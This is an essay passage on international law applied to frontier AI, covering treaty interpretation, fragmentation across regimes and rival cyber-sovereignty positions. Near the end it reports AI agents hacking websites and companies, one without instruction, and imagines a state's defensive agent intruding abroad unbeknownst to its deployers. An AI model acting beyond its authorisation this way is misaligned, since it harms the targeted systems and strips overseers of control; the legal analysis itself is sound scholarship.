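Lawyers disagree about whether a reading that all the parties share must always prevail. In 1966 the International Law Commission wrote that such an agreement "must be read into the treaty". By 2018 it no longer treated the agreement as conclusive. Its commentary quotes the tribunal in *Renco v. Peru* (2016), which insisted that it alone could decide the proper interpretation of the treaty.

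Anthea Roberts, a scholar of investment law, argued in 2010 that arbitrators paid too little attention to the views of the states that had made the treaties. She also recognised that these states are both parties and defendants, and that investors rely on what the treaties promise. This is a good reason to distinguish between treaties. If all the parties to a weapons convention agree on a stricter reading, no one else loses a right, and probably only their own parliaments could complain. But if governments jointly read the right to privacy in a human rights treaty as allowing AI surveillance of everyone's messages, they would be giving away a right that belongs to other people, and a court should resist them.

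The dispute over whether a majority of parties can affect a treaty's meaning has narrowed. In the whaling case, Judge Charlesworth wrote separately that resolutions adopted by a vote have "some consequence" even though they are not an agreement of the parties. The strike opinion supports this view, since the judges held that they must take the majority's practice into account as a supplementary means of interpretation. But such means mostly serve to confirm a meaning, so a majority can strengthen a reading that the words already support but cannot add a new duty.

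### Whose agreement a reading on AI would need

An interpretation of how the Biological Weapons Convention applies to AI models would count as the parties' own only if every party agreed to it, including the many states that have no frontier developers. Most could agree by not objecting at a review conference. Even a unanimous interpretation would not automatically bind a court, because the convention has no clause like NAFTA's that makes such interpretations binding.

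Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two-thirds of those voting could adopt an interpretation of how it applies to AI tools that design toxic chemicals, even if the United States and China objected. The outvoted governments could then argue, as Russia does, that they had never agreed, and the ICJ's recent opinion would support them. The other parties could reply that outvoted governments must still give the decision due regard and explain why they had not, for example, required developers to test their models. That duty comes from a judgment about the whaling convention's own arrangements, so lawyers would have to establish it again for chemical weapons.

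American consent to a new reading would also need support at home. The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974 without being told that the duty to prevent weapons might extend to testing software. If a president accepted that reading at a conference, senators could invoke the principle the Senate adopted after the missile treaty dispute. Asking Congress for a law would give the reading a better chance of outlasting one administration.

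Silence from the United States or China could count as acceptance only if the occasion called for a reaction. A review conference considering a draft is such an occasion, and a delegation that let an article-by-article text pass without comment would find it hard to disown that text later. But if the European Union announced that its AI rules carried out the convention, American or Chinese silence would be very weak evidence of acceptance, because international judges have been reluctant to expect governments to respond to other countries' laws and court rulings. Silence about an expert committee's report would not count as acceptance either.

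The strike opinion is unlikely to make much difference here. Saint Lucia had belonged to the ILO convention since 1980 and stayed silent while supervisory bodies kept repeating their reading, but its silence was only a small part of the judges' argument. No institution has supervised the weapons treaties in relation to AI for even a few years. A court also could not presume a common understanding from another treaty on AI, as the judges did from the covenants, until nearly every state had joined it.

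The two governments are unlikely to stay silent by accident, since a short statement for the record is enough to prevent agreement. They also have reason to be careful about agreeing, because the International Law Commission considers that good faith normally prevents a party from simply disavowing a reading once the parties have agreed on it.

Staying silent is riskier for governments that lack the staff to follow every meeting. Suppose the United States and China both stated at a review conference that the convention places no limits on general-purpose models, and nobody replied. After a few such conferences, American and Chinese lawyers could argue that the other parties had accepted that reading. A small country that disagreed would need only to say so, in a sentence, each time the subject came up.

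Most states have no frontier laboratories, but the formal rules give them equal standing. At a conference that works by consensus, each has the same veto as a great power, and in the chemical weapons body each has one vote. They can also take part in advisory proceedings. In the strike case, twenty-four states filed written statements, including Vanuatu, Somalia and Belize, and the Organisation of African, Caribbean and Pacific States joined at its own request. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, also filed a statement but later withdrew it. Smaller states have much less influence when a group with limited membership, such as the Australia Group, decides which technologies to control.

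Limits on frontier training would restrain companies in a handful of countries, whereas an engineered epidemic or an attack by an AI agent could harm people in any country. If the countries that host the companies can block every new reading of a treaty, the people at risk elsewhere have no say. But a majority that imposed a reading would be voting for burdens it did not have to bear. The ILO gives the regulated side a formal role by seating employers beside governments and unions. A similar arrangement might make AI developers more willing to comply, though employers at the ILO were able to contest an established reading for more than a decade.

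States writing a new AI treaty could specify in advance who may interpret it, by what majority, and whether an outvoted state may opt out. Parliaments would approve these rules along with the rest of the treaty. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could add such rules only by amending the convention.

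## Whether separate interpretations pull the law apart

Rules about who may interpret a treaty apply only within that treaty, but a frontier model can fall under several treaties at once. Different bodies interpret the law on trade, weapons, human rights and crime, and each starts from its own treaty. Lawyers use the term fragmentation for the risk that international law will divide into separate regimes, in which the same question may get conflicting answers.

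The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention might agree that governments must make developers watch for users who are trying to grow a pathogen, which developers can do only by examining people's conversations with their models. The Human Rights Committee might then find that a government violates the right to privacy by ordering developers to scan everyone's conversations. If the government also made foreign developers keep the records on its territory for the police, another country might complain at the WTO that the government had broken its promise to open its market to online services. Each body could be right about its own treaty, and a company would still not know what to do with the conversations.

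Ireland ran into this problem when it objected to a British nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. It brought one claim under a regional treaty on marine pollution and another under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Early in the dispute, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that even identical provisions in different treaties may not mean the same thing, because their contexts, purposes and later practice differ. The European Commission later sued Ireland, and in 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute to an outside tribunal when EU law partly covered it.

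Governments can also exploit the division by choosing which body takes up a question. A government that wants a weak answer on AI can steer the question to a body that works by consensus, where it has a veto, while one that wants a strong answer can ask the General Assembly to request an opinion from the ICJ.

### Thirty-seven national positions

Cyberspace is the closest test of what happens when many governments interpret the same law separately. In *International law* (2026), a chapter in a UNIDIR volume, Gronke and Steinbrecher counted 23 states with published national positions in December 2021, when a UN working group open to all members began its talks. Twelve more states published positions before the group finished in 2025, and Belgium and Slovenia followed, bringing the total to 37. The African Union, with 55 members, issued a common position in January 2024, and the European Union,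 with 27, did so that November. Since 16 of the 37 states belong to one of these unions, about 103 states now have a view on record. This is consistent with the "over 100" that EU diplomats cited in July 2026 (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026).

States agree that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to what they do with computers, that they have jurisdiction over the computer infrastructure on their territory, and that they must settle disputes peacefully. Several say that tampering with another country's elections, for example, may violate the ban on intervention.

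All this writing has added little to what states jointly agree on. Gronke and Steinbrecher show that the working group's final report mostly repeated wording from earlier talks or from the Charter. States could not agree whether a cyber operation can count as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. Most affirmed that the laws of war apply to cyber operations in armed conflict, but Russia, China and Cuba were among those with reservations. The report records only that states expressed views on the subject. China also distrusts regional positions and wants a "universally-accepted consensus", according to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy.

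### The Tallinn Manual and the rule on sovereignty

Many governments worked out their views on how existing law applies to cyber operations partly in response to the *Tallinn Manual*. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited institute in Tallinn, invited a group of international lawyers to write it. The first edition (2013) dealt mainly with war, and *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) extended it to peacetime, with 154 rules and a commentary. The lawyers wrote in a personal capacity, and neither NATO nor its members adopted the manual. Like the Oxford Process statements, it is scholarship that a court may consult. It is influential because its numbered rules are detailed enough for a foreign ministry to say exactly where it disagrees.

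Rule 4 of the manual forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, either by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to government. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), a post in a Harvard law journal, explains that most of the experts thought spying through a network did not breach the rule unless it also had harmful effects on the target state's territory.

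Britain rejects the idea that sovereignty is itself a binding rule in cyberspace. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) treats it as a general principle that does not by itself prohibit anything beyond coercive intervention. On this view, a foreign agency that secretly breaks into a British ministry's network does not necessarily violate international law.

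The African Union takes a stricter view than the manual. Its position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union* (2024), treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure in another state as unlawful, however little harm it does. The Union argues that a minimum threshold of harm would favour states with the greatest technical skill. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* shows that France and Iran have taken a similar view of intrusions into their own systems, so the split does not follow the usual political alliances.

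The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats a violation of sovereignty as a wrongful act in itself and repeats the manual's two grounds, but sets no threshold. Member states remain free to keep their own positions, so France and less strict governments could approve the same text.

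The table applies the three positions to AI agents.

| Case | African Union | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's agent copies files from a foreign ministry and damages nothing | Unlawful | Unclear | Lawful unless coercive |
| A state's agent shuts down a foreign hospital's computers | Unlawful | Very probably unlawful | Can be unlawful as an intervention |
| A company's agent hacks foreign systems, and its government knows but does nothing | The government breaches its duty of due diligence | The same | The government ignores a voluntary norm |

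States disagree most about the acts that cause the least harm. In its statement, the UK government argues that different theories should not stop states from reaching common conclusions about particular situations. In a 2019 paper, Chatham House suggested that governments might agree more readily on whether a given act is unlawful than on whether sovereignty is a rule or a principle. For this reason, many states in the UN working group wanted to discuss realistic scenarios. In 2023 UNIDIR held a workshop based on such scenarios, with support from Britain, France, China and Russia, among others.

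The case in the third row of the table is more worrying. In 2015 a group of UN experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The UK government now takes the fact that states call this norm non-binding as a sign that there is too little practice to establish a customary duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Dias and Sagoo warned about watered-down standards but gave no example like this one, in which a government uses the weak version of a duty as evidence against the strong one. The European Union and the African Union still regard the duty as binding, so the norm did not destroy it. But if governments wrote voluntary norms on testing frontier models, one of them could later cite those norms to argue that the law requires no tests.

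### When an AI system crosses a border by itself

The dispute about sovereignty has begun to involve AI. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (Tsvetelina van Benthem, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several intrusions that AI agents carried out in 2026. OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In late September the press reported that another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. Anthropic reported its fourth incident that month.

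Companies' agents carried out all these intrusions, but under both the African and the European positions, an act breaches the sovereignty rule only if it is attributable to a state. Van Benthem therefore asks what would happen if a state's own defensive system mounted an operation in another country without its deployers' knowledge. The answer depends on whether the rule requires intent. The African Union's wording, "any unauthorized access", leaves a state little room to argue that the intrusion was accidental. Under the British view, the state would probably have broken no rule, because that view requires coercion, which is hard to commit by accident.

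She also considers AI as a target. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and she thinks such decisions may affect how the duty to respect sovereignty applies. If they do, the same intrusion could be more serious in a country that has designated its data centres than in one that has not. Britain would gain little from its designation, since it denies that the duty exists as a separate rule.

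Due diligence could also come to mean different things in different fields. In its climate opinion, the ICJ required states to actively seek the information they need to assess a risk. The EU's declaration on cyberspace does not require states to monitor all cyber activities on their territory in advance. A government that hosts a frontier developer might prefer the cyber standard and wait until somebody reports an attack. The two standards are compatible if lawyers apply them carefully, because supervising a few companies known to build dangerous systems is very different from monitoring every network in the country.

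The UN handles AI in separate tracks. The General Assembly's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel that informs it may cover only non-military matters. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that the UN has added a forum on military uses. The expert group on autonomous weapons has its own mandate, and so does the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN body that took over the talks on cyber operations. If a developer sells the same model to a bank and an army, the civilian panel could study the model's tendency to deceive users but not what this means for a commander who relies on it.

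Small states find it hard to follow so many bodies. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN advisory body's review of prominent international efforts to govern AI. The G7 members had joined all of them, and more than a hundred states had joined none.

### Reading treaties together

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention offers a remedy by requiring interpreters to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between ...". In the example of the pathogen and the private conversations, the Human Rights Committee could treat preventing biological weapons as a legitimate reason for some monitoring. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could accept that scanning everyone is not a "necessary" measure if checking suspicious accounts would be enough. A company could then comply with both treaties.

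In 2006 an International Law Commission study group led by Martti Koskenniemi concluded in its report on fragmentation that no regime is isolated from general international law. When several rules bear on one issue, interpreters should as far as possible read them as a single set of compatible obligations. If that fails, they can use older techniques, such as preferring the more specific rule or giving priority to the UN Charter. The group chose not to address which court should decide when several have jurisdiction, so its methods can help a judge who wants to avoid a conflict but cannot make two institutions agree.

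Lawyers also dispute whom Article 31(3)(c) means by "the parties". The WTO panel that left open the status of the precautionary principle in 2006 had to decide whether to consider the biodiversity convention and its protocol on genetically modified organisms. It held that it had to take another treaty into account only if the treaty bound every WTO member, and the United States belonged to neither agreement. Taiwan is a WTO member but cannot join UN treaties, so hardly any UN treaty could pass this test. Koskenniemi's group preferred to ask whether the states in the dispute were bound. The panel's test would keep an AI convention with forty parties out of trade law, while the group's test would let a judge use it in a dispute between two states that had both joined.

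Treaty bodies can also issue joint interpretations. In 2014 the UN committees on discrimination against women and on the rights of the child adopted a joint text on harmful practices such as child marriage, so that governments would not receive two sets of advice. The Council of Europe's committees on cybercrime and child protection did something similar for AI-generated abuse material in 2026. This method would suit the biological and chemical weapons conventions, because both cover toxins such as ricin, and a model that helps someone make ricin raises the same question under each. But a joint statement would need the support of two bodies, and the biological convention has no scientific body to prepare it.

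### New treaties divide the law too

New treaties can also divide the law, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and older treaties continue to apply between the rest. Russia, for example, never joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and proposed the UN one. Both conventions use the same test for hacking tools, but the Budapest parties interpret it through their committee, while the UN convention will have a conference of its own parties. Neither body can bind the other, so a retrained language model might count as a hacking tool under one treaty and not the other.

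The Council of Europe intended its AI convention to unite its members and other democracies. Drafters completed the text in March 2024 after 19 months of negotiation, with Canada, Japan and the United States among the ten non-European participants, and the Council adopted it that May. According to an essay published by Chatham House, the drafters left governments as much flexibility as possible so that more countries would join. Each party may either apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures". EU members apply EU rules among themselves. Two parties could therefore both comply while one regulated its developers strictly and the other relied on softer measures.

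Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. The drafters required only five ratifications for it to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members. That made an early start possible, but the convention can be in force while most countries with AI developers remain outside it. China and India took no part in the negotiations.

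A treaty has a list of parties, but interpretation produces no such list. Roughly ninety UN members have not stated a position on cyberspace, for example, so nobody knows what they think the law requires there. However, governments that interpret the same text differently still share that text, and they can bring their interpretations closer together without ratifying anything.

### Which disagreements matter

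Many differences between interpretations do no harm. Völkerrechtsblog's *Divergent Digital Futures* finds that the African Union's position on cyberspace stresses vulnerable groups and the right to development, while the EU pays these little attention. A state can follow both positions. For frontier AI, it also matters little whether an attack on a hospital violates sovereignty or the ban on intervention, as long as governments agree that it is illegal. Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, one country could test models before release and another could monitor users, and both approaches might prevent weapons equally well.

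Disagreement about what a host state must do before any harm occurs is much more serious. If one government thinks diligence requires it to test frontier models and another disagrees, a company in the second country can release a model that people everywhere can copy. The first government's stricter interpretation then makes its citizens no safer. Companies might also move to the more permissive country, although data centres are hard to move.

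Governments also need to agree on how they may respond to a breach. The EU declaration allows an injured state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts permitted in reply to another state's breach. The African Union has reserved its position on them. If a British defensive agent strayed into an African government's network, Britain might see no breach and regard any retaliation as the first illegal act. Each government would believe that the other had started the dispute, and the agents could act again before the two governments' lawyers had spoken.
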